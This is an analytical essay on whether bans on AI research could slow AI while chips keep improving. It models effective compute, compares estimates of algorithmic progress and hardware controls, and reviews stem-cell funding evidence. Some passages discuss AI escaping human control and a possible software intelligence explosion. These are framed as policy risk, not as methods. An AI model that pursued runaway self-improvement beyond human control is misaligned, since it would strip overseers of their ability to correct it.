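# Can bans on AI research slow AI while hardware keeps improving?

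## What research bans and hardware controls are, and how they interact

A research restriction on AI is a rule that limits publishing, collaborating on, funding or carrying out some kind of AI research. A research ban is the strictest form and forbids the work outright. A hardware control is a rule about who may make, buy, rent or use the specialised chips that AI runs on, and for what. People who want to slow AI development, usually because they fear that very capable systems would escape human control, have proposed both. But a government could adopt one without the other. For example, it could ban research on new AI methods while chipmakers kept selling more and better chips every year. It is far from obvious how much the ban would then slow AI development.

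In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules in place. Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill against self-improving AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had already published a draft treaty that would restrict both chips and research, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

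### The three inputs to AI progress

CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a primer from a Georgetown University think tank, names the three inputs to modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. Data is what the model learns from. For GPT-3, a 2020 language model, OpenAI engineers filtered almost a trillion words down to about 540 gigabytes of text, designed a model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it for days on high-performance computers.

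All three depend on people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that researchers developed the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, from a new idea, with about as much data and compute as they had before. Finding better methods that reach the same capability with less compute is called algorithmic progress, and a research ban targets this part of AI development.

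Effective compute puts methods and machines on one scale. It is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, so its yearly growth is a product:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending on chips × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is how much calculation per second a dollar of hardware buys, and efficiency here includes gains from better data. If, for illustration, each of the three factors doubled in a year, effective compute would rise eightfold. A research ban that stopped algorithmic progress would leave a fourfold rise, and a hardware control that froze the chips would leave a twofold rise.

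The factors affect one another, although the formula treats them as independent. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so a chip shortage also slows research. Some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, bring larger benefits when more compute is used, so cheaper chips can make an old idea more valuable. A cap on compute also gives developers more reason to look for methods that need less of it, though Sastry and colleagues note that this incentive is already very strong.

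### What each research restriction blocks

An AI idea develops and spreads in stages. Someone funds the work, a researcher tests the idea, colleagues help get it running, the lab makes it public, and other labs build it into their own models. Different restrictions affect different stages.

A funding restriction acts before any work starts, by cutting off salaries and the compute for experiments. The work remains legal for anyone with other funding. Because corporations spend billions of dollars of their own money on AI research, ending public grants alone would probably leave most frontier research unaffected.

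A restriction on named areas makes the experiment itself an offence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that governments identify and ban specific lines of algorithmic research, and Khanna's ban on self-improving AI is of the same type. These restrictions are hard to define because officials have to describe the forbidden work before anyone has done it.

Restrictions on collaboration, such as visa refusals or bans on joint projects, limit how much researchers in different countries can work together but let them continue their own research. These restrictions mainly block the spread of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and that published papers leave out.

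A restriction on publication lets a lab make a discovery and keep it, but stops everyone else from picking it up. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* (If Anyone Builds It) suggests export controls that would make it illegal to share certain AI research without a licence. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) described a gentler arrangement, in which a journal checks a result and announces that it exists but holds back the details until later. The physicist Leo Szilard and others used a similar arrangement in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. In both cases the lab that made the discovery loses little, so a publication rule slows followers more than leaders. It adds less where leading labs already keep their methods to themselves.

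### Better chips, more chips, and the controls on each

"Hardware keeps advancing" can mean that each chip gets better for its price, or that firms buy more chips. The first depends on engineers and factories, while the second depends on money, electricity and factory capacity. The largest data centres of 2025 already held hundreds of thousands of chips and cost billions of dollars.

Different rules affect the price-performance of chips and the number produced. A ban on chip-design research would slow improvements in price-performance but leave firms free to order more of the existing chips. A cap on production would limit the number of chips, though each new chip might still improve on the last. A ban that covers only AI methods would restrict neither. A halt to new construction would leave existing data centres in place, and ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, from a group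 campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, argues that these can run ever more powerful models as algorithms grow more efficient.

The main hardware controls, some in force and some only on paper, are these:

- Export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips, or of the equipment for making them, to certain countries.
- A production moratorium would stop factories from making new AI chips.
- A chip registry would record where AI chips are and who holds them.
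- Know-your-customer rules would make cloud companies identify clients who rent very large amounts of compute.
- A training threshold forbids training runs above a set number of operations, which the MIRI draft treaty puts at 10^24 FLOP.
- A cluster limit keeps large groups of chips inside monitored facilities, and the draft treaty draws the line at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
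- Built-in caps, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes, would have the chip itself enforce a ceiling on calculation.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research too

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour strict hardware controls but think they would not last on their own, so they also want to stop AI research. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the book's website, says that the transformer algorithm made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips, and that another breakthrough or two of that kind might let people train powerful AI on home computers. Governments would then have to police those computers too, and their controls "would need to become onerous, and would fail more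 quickly".

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and says that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Suppose that 10,000 H100s could train a dangerous model today. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, then in a little under six years 16 H100s could do the same job in the same time, and the draft treaty's cluster limit would no longer apply to the project. If the requirement falls sixtyfold a year, that point arrives in about a year and a half. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

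Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it because they worry about both steady algorithmic progress and sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump could arrive with little warning. An approach other than deep learning might also work with far less compute, in which case counting chips would not help much.

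Tight limits on compute might slow algorithmic research indirectly, by restricting the experiments researchers can run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and recommends combining them with legal measures.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some would share results underground. But they expect a law against publishing new algorithms to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and almost every company, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Scher, in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), is more cautious and guesses that criminalisation would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The share remaining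 in Scher's estimate is 10 to 100 times as large, though it measures effort rather than people. Neither estimate comes from data, and Scher calls his own speculative. Progress might fall by less than effort does if the people who carry on are the most able or still have the easiest discoveries ahead of them.

Not every proposal for a halt treats a research ban as essential. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that a moratorium on chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades even without a research ban, because the hardware such AI needs may not exist yet. That premise becomes less likely to hold as more data centres open.

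The automation of AI research is a further complication, and may be the largest. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Interviewing human scientists would then accomplish little, and a research ban would largely become a rule about which programs chips may run.

### Why advocates of compute governance start with chips

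Compute governance means using control over chips to steer AI, and the fullest case for it is still the one that Sastry and colleagues made in 2024. Chips are physical objects, so a government can find them and keep them from people. Ideas are hard to hold back once somebody has published them, since anyone can copy a paper at almost no cost. They score each input on four properties that matter to a regulator:

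| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Can a regulator keep people from using it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Can a regulator measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

The scores are judgements, but facts support them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is hard to hide. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Talent scores lower partly because privacy and the freedoms of thought and association rightly limit what a state may do to researchers.

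Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise, which is that a given level of AI performance takes fewer operations each year and a dollar buys more of them. But they focus on the most capable systems, which they expect to stay in the hands of a few firms with very large data centres, because the compute needed to lead the field keeps rising even as the compute needed to match a 2023 model falls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that efficient algorithms usually also help whoever has the most chips, and infers that governing the frontier as it advances will probably be enough.

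I think the two camps disagree about what makes AI dangerous. If the danger comes mainly from one system being far ahead of everything that could defend against it, controlling the biggest clusters covers most of the risk, even as algorithms improve. If any system above some fixed level of capability could do catastrophic harm, larger systems elsewhere don't remove the danger, and hardware controls work only until small clusters reach that level.

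AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A developer can raise a model's abilities after training by giving it more computing time per question. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, yields comparable abilities with much less compute and may keep the new model under the threshold.

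### Why sceptics expect bans to fail or backfire

Grace's essay answers many of the standard objections. One is that research would move abroad, so restraint in the United States would slow American labs and leave the field to others, perhaps less careful ones. Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, which is why they want a treaty. The objection isn't specific to research bans, since ControlAI raises it about limits on data centres, which companies can build abroad. Researchers are presumably easier to move than data centres, but they also need to work somewhere that has chips.

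Grace replies that rivals need not race to build powerful AI if it may kill them, and illustrates this with a two-player game. A player loses 1 unit by building powerful AI. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10. Otherwise, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if both hold back. If the other player is going to build anyway, building is worth −6 and holding back −10. So each player does best by copying the other. Grace invented the numbers, and with a low enough chance of disaster the game becomes an ordinary arms race. On this account, whether research relocates depends heavily on what governments elsewhere believe about the risk.

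Sceptics also argue that a ban would stop useful science. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, predicted that regulation to slow research would fail politically, because voters and businesses like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Grace counters that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, citing American regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example shows that restraint can last, and gives some idea of the harm it can do. For AI, much would depend on how narrowly lawmakers could write the rule. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that their bill would ban.

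The remaining objection is that a research ban could create an overhang, a stock of resources that builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends. If a ban froze methods while chips kept improving, researchers could return to far more compute than they had before and try years of shelved ideas on it at once. The jump would be smaller if firms had used the chips to train ever larger models with the old methods, because AI would have advanced during the ban and less would be left unused at the end. Hardware controls without research restrictions risk the reverse, a buildup of better methods without enough chips to use them.

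### What the evidence has to show

Much of this dispute is about facts. A ban could slow AI a great deal, even as chips improve, if most progress comes from new research. But if most of it comes from spending and cheaper computation, AI would keep advancing quickly even under a perfectly enforced ban. A ban also has to reduce the research, and scientists might carry on in secret, under another name or in another country. If it does keep a method from being published, the delay lasts only until somebody else discovers the same thing. Slowing AI this way would also prevent some useful work and give governments powers over scientists that they would not otherwise hold.

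## How much AI progress would continue on hardware alone

A perfectly enforced ban on research into AI methods would stop improvement in algorithms, one of the three factors that make up effective compute. The other two, spending on chips and chip price-performance, could keep growing. How much the ban would slow AI depends on how much progress those two would produce on their own.

### How fast each factor is growing

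The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these give 5.2-fold growth a year, so higher spending and better chips account for roughly all of the growth in compute, and spending accounts for most of it. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so hardware could improve a little or a lot during a ban of a year or two.

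Spending on compute shows little sign of slowing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's total. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to training budgets.

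The rate for algorithms is much less certain. For a couple of years the standard estimate was a threefold gain a year, which Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2024 after studying language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its error range runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho guesses that the gain is about 10-fold a year including post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. He gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

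Several other estimates stay close to the old figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with open models and, after removing the effect of falling hardware prices, gets about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with an Epoch AI figure and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and finds that all three imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. But Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that he gets only 1.6-fold when he holds the data and model size fixed. Much of the gap between 1.6 and 10 probably reflects what each estimate counts, since Ho's figure includes gains from better data and post-training and Gundlach's does not.

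### A hundredfold gain with and without research

With these rates it is easy to work out how long a given gain would take. For a hundredfold rise in effective compute, the formula is

years needed = log 100 ÷ log (yearly growth in effective compute)

The table shows how much AI progress would continue under two kinds of budget. With a fixed budget, developers spend the same amount every year and gain only from cheaper computation. With rising spending, they spend enough to keep training compute growing fivefold a year.

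| Algorithmic progress | Fixed budget (compute grows 1.49× a year) | Rising spending (compute grows 5× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 3× a year | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.6× a year | 5.3 years | 2.2 years |
| None (a perfect research ban) | 11.5 years | 2.9 years |

In the row for threefold algorithmic progress, a perfect ban would delay the hundredfold gain by about eight and a half years on a fixed budget, but by only a little over one year if spending keeps rising. Even if algorithms have been improving tenfold a year, the delay with rising spending is only about 20 months. The delay from a research ban therefore depends far more on whether spending keeps rising than on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

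Spending is unlikely to grow 3.5-fold a year indefinitely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists electric power, capital and the size of the economy among the possible limits. It also notes that AI companies pay for most of their computing with investors' money rather than revenue. If a research ban made better models look less likely, investors might put in less. The ban would then slow hardware as well, bringing the outcome closer to the fixed-budget column without any rule on chips.

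But a ban could also free up computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work that never reached a public product. If a ban made most of those experiments illegal, a company could in principle switch the chips to training. It might then have up to ten times as much compute for its next model, an increase that would take 1.4 years at the recent pace of growth. The real gain would be smaller, since large training runs need trial runs, but it would arrive in the first year or so of the ban.

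### When some research survives the ban

No ban would stop all research. Scher guesses that between 1% and 10% of the effort would continue. Progress would not necessarily fall in the same proportion, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work.

If the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of research effort, a 90% cut in effort would leave about 32% of the rate. A threefold yearly gain would fall to about 1.4-fold, and the hundredfold rise in effective compute would take 6.2 years on a fixed budget, compared with 11.5 under a perfect ban. With rising spending, it would take 2.4 years, compared with 2.9. A 99% cut would leave a tenth of the rate, and the rise would take about nine years on a fixed budget.

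The square root is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. If progress were proportional to effort, a 90% cut in effort would leave 10% of the rate of progress. If progress varied as the fourth root of effort, more than half the rate would remain.

A static calculation like this also misses the way ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which for AI can be written as

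growth rate of efficiency = (research effort)^λ ÷ (efficiency already reached)^β

Here λ is the exponent, which was one half in the square-root example, and β measures how quickly discoveries become harder as the field advances. When efficiency grows steadily, its growth rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put both growth rates at about threefold a year, which makes λ/β roughly 1. This value is tentative because they have little data on how labs divide their research budgets.

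If it is about right, steady progress in algorithms has required research effort to triple every year. Progress would therefore gradually slow if the group of researchers still working underground didn't grow. With λ and β both at one half, the rate of progress, already cut to a third, would halve in about six years. A law that let existing researchers carry on but stopped labs from adding people and experimental compute would also slow progress eventually, and would be far less drastic than a ban.

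### Why the factors do not simply multiply

All of this assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found it badly wrong.

A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" investigated the sources of this gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much extra compute the weakened version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes made the modern model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. Multiplying the individual savings would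 have predicted 21.7 times. Including published estimates for better data and other untested changes, the total gain was still less than 100 times.

The rest of the 22,000-fold gain seems to come from innovations that help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a loose standard of accuracy to 29-fold at a stricter one that took more compute to reach. Extending this trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable 2023 model, they estimate a 352-fold advantage for early transformers. The second scale-dependent innovation is Chinchilla scaling, named after a DeepMind model, which is a rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. It contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes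 a factor of 2.6.

Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. So most of the efficiency that forecasters had credited to a steady stream of discoveries may have come from these two innovations and a great deal of hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues work through a case in which nobody invents anything and developers only train ever larger transformers. These models appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but they don't become any more efficient than an earlier transformer. Some of the threefold yearly gain in the table is probably of this kind. That part would continue under a research ban for as long as compute kept growing, so the ban would cause less delay than the table suggests.

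More hardware can also make old ideas useful. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to cut the memory that a transformer uses. It looked unremarkable when it was tested in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare. As models grew, memory ran short and developers of several large models adopted it. Other published methods may have benefits that nobody has seen yet because nobody has tried them at sufficient scale. A ban on new methods might not cover them, depending on whether the law treated testing an old idea on a bigger computer as research.

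Cunningham and colleagues offer a deliberately extreme model of the effect:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the available methods and T is training compute, both in arbitrary units. Suppose that A is 10, T is 1 and capability is 1, so the methods are better than current hardware can exploit. If a ban freezes A and compute grows tenfold, capability rises to 100, because the extra compute raises capability tenfold directly and another tenfold by making better use of the methods. At fivefold growth a year, this hundredfold gain takes 1.4 years instead of the 2.9 in the table. After that, the existing methods are fully exploited, and another tenfold rise in compute raises capability only tenfold. In this model, a research ban would slow progress little at first and more later.

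The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the scaling comparison had 29 million parameters, so their results depend on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude of compute. The two innovations still account for most of the gains if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25% in either direction. But the experiments leave out better data, post-training and everything invented after 2023. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho points out that AI had improved over the previous year even though training compute had not grown much. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

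Work on training data would be hard to cover in a ban on AI research. Ho suspects that data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. This data includes text written by other models and practice tasks for training by trial and error, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A contractor who writes ten thousand practice problems in accounting isn't obviously doing AI research, so a ban aimed at algorithms would probably let that work continue.

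The same findings make limits on hardware look more effective. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might be worth a factor of 20. That is less than the factor of 32 from a decade of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip performance doubles every two years. They conclude that a limit on compute could also substantially slow progress in algorithms, and could keep researchers from noticing promising methods.

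### The dispute over faster catch-up estimates

Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about small clusters depends on the rate of catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. This rate can be much higher than the rate at which better methods advance the frontier.

Scher estimated in 2025 that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about 16-fold a year. His overall guess, listed in Ho's Epoch AI survey, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. At 20-fold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would fit under the draft treaty's 16-chip limit in a little over two years, compared with almost six years if the compute needed fell threefold a year.

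The method is to pick a level of benchmark performance, find the models that reach it with the least training compute, and draw a line through them over time. The line often includes only a handful of models, and the results vary widely. One performance level gave an improvement of about 30,000-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute and came out roughly a month later, which would imply a fivefold gain every month. That rate is implausible, so Ho puts more trust in the median across levels. He adds that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work.

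Distillation also complicates the estimates. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer catching up to an existing model can save that much, so the fast estimates are a fair guide to how quickly capabilities spread. But distillation doesn't help a developer go beyond the best existing model, so a 20-fold yearly gain doesn't belong in the table of hundredfold gains above.

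Even the threefold estimate may be too high. Labs with more compute also tend to have better researchers and data, so a statistical estimate of progress over time can wrongly include the advantages of rich labs. Parker Whitfill, an economist who now works at the AI evaluator METR, argued that correcting for this could lower the growth rate in Ho's 2024 study by as much as a factor of nine. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating for his paper. He still thinks the compute needed for a given level of performance falls several-fold a year, partly because of direct comparisons between models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

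The argument that research bans are needed to keep chip controls working depends as much on the cause of fast catch-up as on its speed. Distillation is a known technique that anyone with access to a strong model's outputs can use. If distillation causes most of the catch-up, a ban on inventing new methods would do little to stop models trained on small clusters from reaching today's frontier. Regulators would have to restrict access to strong models or stop developers from training new ones.

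### Overhang after each kind of ban

A temporary ban, unlike the permanent one considered so far, could create an overhang, in which progress jumps once the ban ends. Suppose governments ban research for five years, training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and algorithms would otherwise have improved threefold a year. When the ban ends, developers have about 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, but their methods are 243 times less efficient than they would have been. If developers made up all the lost ground within a year, effective compute would rise about 3,600-fold in that year. The normal rise is 15-fold, so regulators and safety researchers would face about three years of ordinary progress in one year.

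That is close to the worst case, and there are good reasons to expect less. Catching up in a year would require research to run at six times its usual rate. Under the square-root assumption, this takes 36 times the usual effort, which no company could achieve by hiring. Investors also may not pay for five years of hardware while better methods are illegal, and without their money the chips would not accumulate.

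Even in the worst case, AI at the end of the sixth year would be no more capable than it would have been without a ban. The ban would do harm by making the change faster, but it would also give people five years with less capable AI. A supporter of the ban can reasonably accept that trade if people use the five years to make AI safer. The trade looks much worse if people just wait, or if safety research also stalls because it needs the newest models.

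A hardware ban can cause an overhang of methods. In the extreme model that Cunningham and colleagues describe, researchers working on frozen hardware would keep developing methods that bring no benefit until the hardware improves. Once compute started growing again, each tenfold increase would raise capability a hundredfold until the hardware had caught up.

If a hardware ban stopped chip production, new chips would have to be made and installed after it ended. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the jump in computing power would be spread out and visible from a distance. A research ban would have no such delay, because the chips would already be running when it ended. Nor would a hardware ban that limited only how people used existing chips, since an operator who had split up a large cluster to comply could reconnect it quickly. If Gundlach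 and colleagues are right that progress in algorithms depends on growing compute, a hardware ban would also leave fewer unused methods to apply when it ended.

### When AI does the research

Once AI systems can do research, chips could also supply the extra research effort that companies can't hire people to do. The calculations above leave out this effect because they treat hardware and research as separate inputs.

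Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI can do all the work of AI R&D, progress could speed up dramatically even on a fixed stock of chips. Companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These would improve the software, which would make the researchers better or cheaper to run and so lead to further improvements. Progress would accelerate if doubling all the research ever done more than doubled software efficiency, and would otherwise slow down. Eth and Davidson compare past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and conclude that the returns to research are probably high enough for progress to accelerate.

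A fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. One response is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips would do more of both each year.

Ho thinks the argument overlooks the compute used for training. If past efficiency gains came largely from scaling up a few methods, then researchers deserve less of the credit, and automated researchers would achieve less on fixed hardware than the historical record suggests. But published estimates of the returns assume that software improves only threefold a year, a weakness he credits Eth and Davidson with pointing out, and his own tenfold figure would make the returns look several times larger. He leans towards compute being a strong limit, though he gives roughly a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software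 improvement within a single year. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, also objects that it may be hard to divide research among millions of virtual workers and combine their results.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to this threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that the company's models had gained since early 2025, that is about 9% a point, below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic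 staff survey for its small sample and its framing. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and they don't rule out AI crossing the threshold soon.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment that METR published in November 2026, based on unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration, but Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks removed from the public version, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most to the dispute over compute.

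Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has likewise called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but his statement and METR's findings together make it hard to argue that AI contributes little to AI research.

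METR measured the speed-up while Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, and no lab has tried to sustain that pace of progress with a fixed number of chips. The acceleration is therefore evidence about AI research with plenty of new hardware, and doesn't show that software can advance quickly on fixed hardware. A research ban without chip controls would still leave researchers with plenty of new hardware.

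If automation doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold, and such a ban would prevent more progress if it stopped the work. But automation would also make the work easier to continue in secret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that world AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, if AI systems did all the research, a hidden project that started with a tenth of the former research effort and kept a constant share of the world's chips would return to the full effort in about two years without recruiting any scientists.

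## Measured effects of funding bans, secrecy orders and broken collaboration

The calculations so far start from guesses about how much research a ban would stop. There is no broad ban on AI research to learn from, but economists have measured what happened to research after governments cut off funding for a field, ordered inventors to keep their work secret or broke off contact with foreign scientists.

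### How difference-in-differences works

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. A researcher picks a group that a policy affected and a similar group that it didn't affect, measures both before and after, and subtracts one change from the other:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the unaffected group

Suppose a restricted field grows from 100 papers a year to 110, while a similar unrestricted field grows from 100 to 150. Without the restrictions, the first field would presumably have reached 150 too, so the estimated loss is 40 papers a year, even though the field grew.

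The weak point of these comparisons is the assumption that the two groups would have stayed on similar paths without the policy. Researchers can check that the paths were similar beforehand, but not that they would have remained so. The policy also must not affect the comparison group. If ten papers' worth of work moves from a restricted country to an unrestricted one, the gap between them widens by 20 papers while world output stays the same. A ban meant to slow AI has to reduce research worldwide, and most of these studies measure only how far one group fell behind another.

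### Stem cell research after the 2001 funding limits

James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can develop into any cell type in the body, but scientists had to destroy embryos to get them. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines. Researchers could still use private or state money to create and study new lines, but laboratories that also took federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate.

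*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared human embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference, a technique for silencing genes. American scientists pioneered both fields in the same year, but no government restricted RNA interference, and the methods differed so much that laboratories couldn't easily switch between them. The study counted the papers by American and foreign authors that cited 16 founding papers on stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. If America's share of these citing papers fell for stem cells but held steady for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

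American stem cell research fell an estimated 35–40% below its expected level. The shortfall was 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002–2003, then shrank to 29% in 2004–2007, and by 2007 it was no longer detectable.

Rich universities led the recovery. Research at the top 25 American universities was almost back to normal after 2003, while other institutions never fully caught up. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, roughly twice what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Teams of American scientists and foreign co-authors also recovered, with their output returning to its expected level after a drop in 2001. State governments contributed little to the start of the rebound, since the first state grants for research projects came only in December 2005.

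The timing of the fall doesn't quite fit this account. Furman and colleagues estimate that it takes six months to a year to go from starting a project to publishing it, so a policy announced in August can't explain much of the drop in 2001. They attribute that year's fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put pending grant applications on hold. If they are right, the prospect of a restriction did about as much damage as the restriction itself. But the fall could also have come early because American stem cell research was losing ground for some unrelated reason.

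The estimate also depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues used research on animal and adult stem cells instead of RNA interference, most of the effect disappeared, except in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because scientists could switch from human embryonic cells to mouse cells. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field, which should have made the measured gap larger. Perhaps the policy discouraged all American stem cell research, since many laboratories worked with several types of cell. If not, the 35–40% figure is probably too high.

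### Where the stem cell work went

A later study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and more than their 29% share of other stem cell research.

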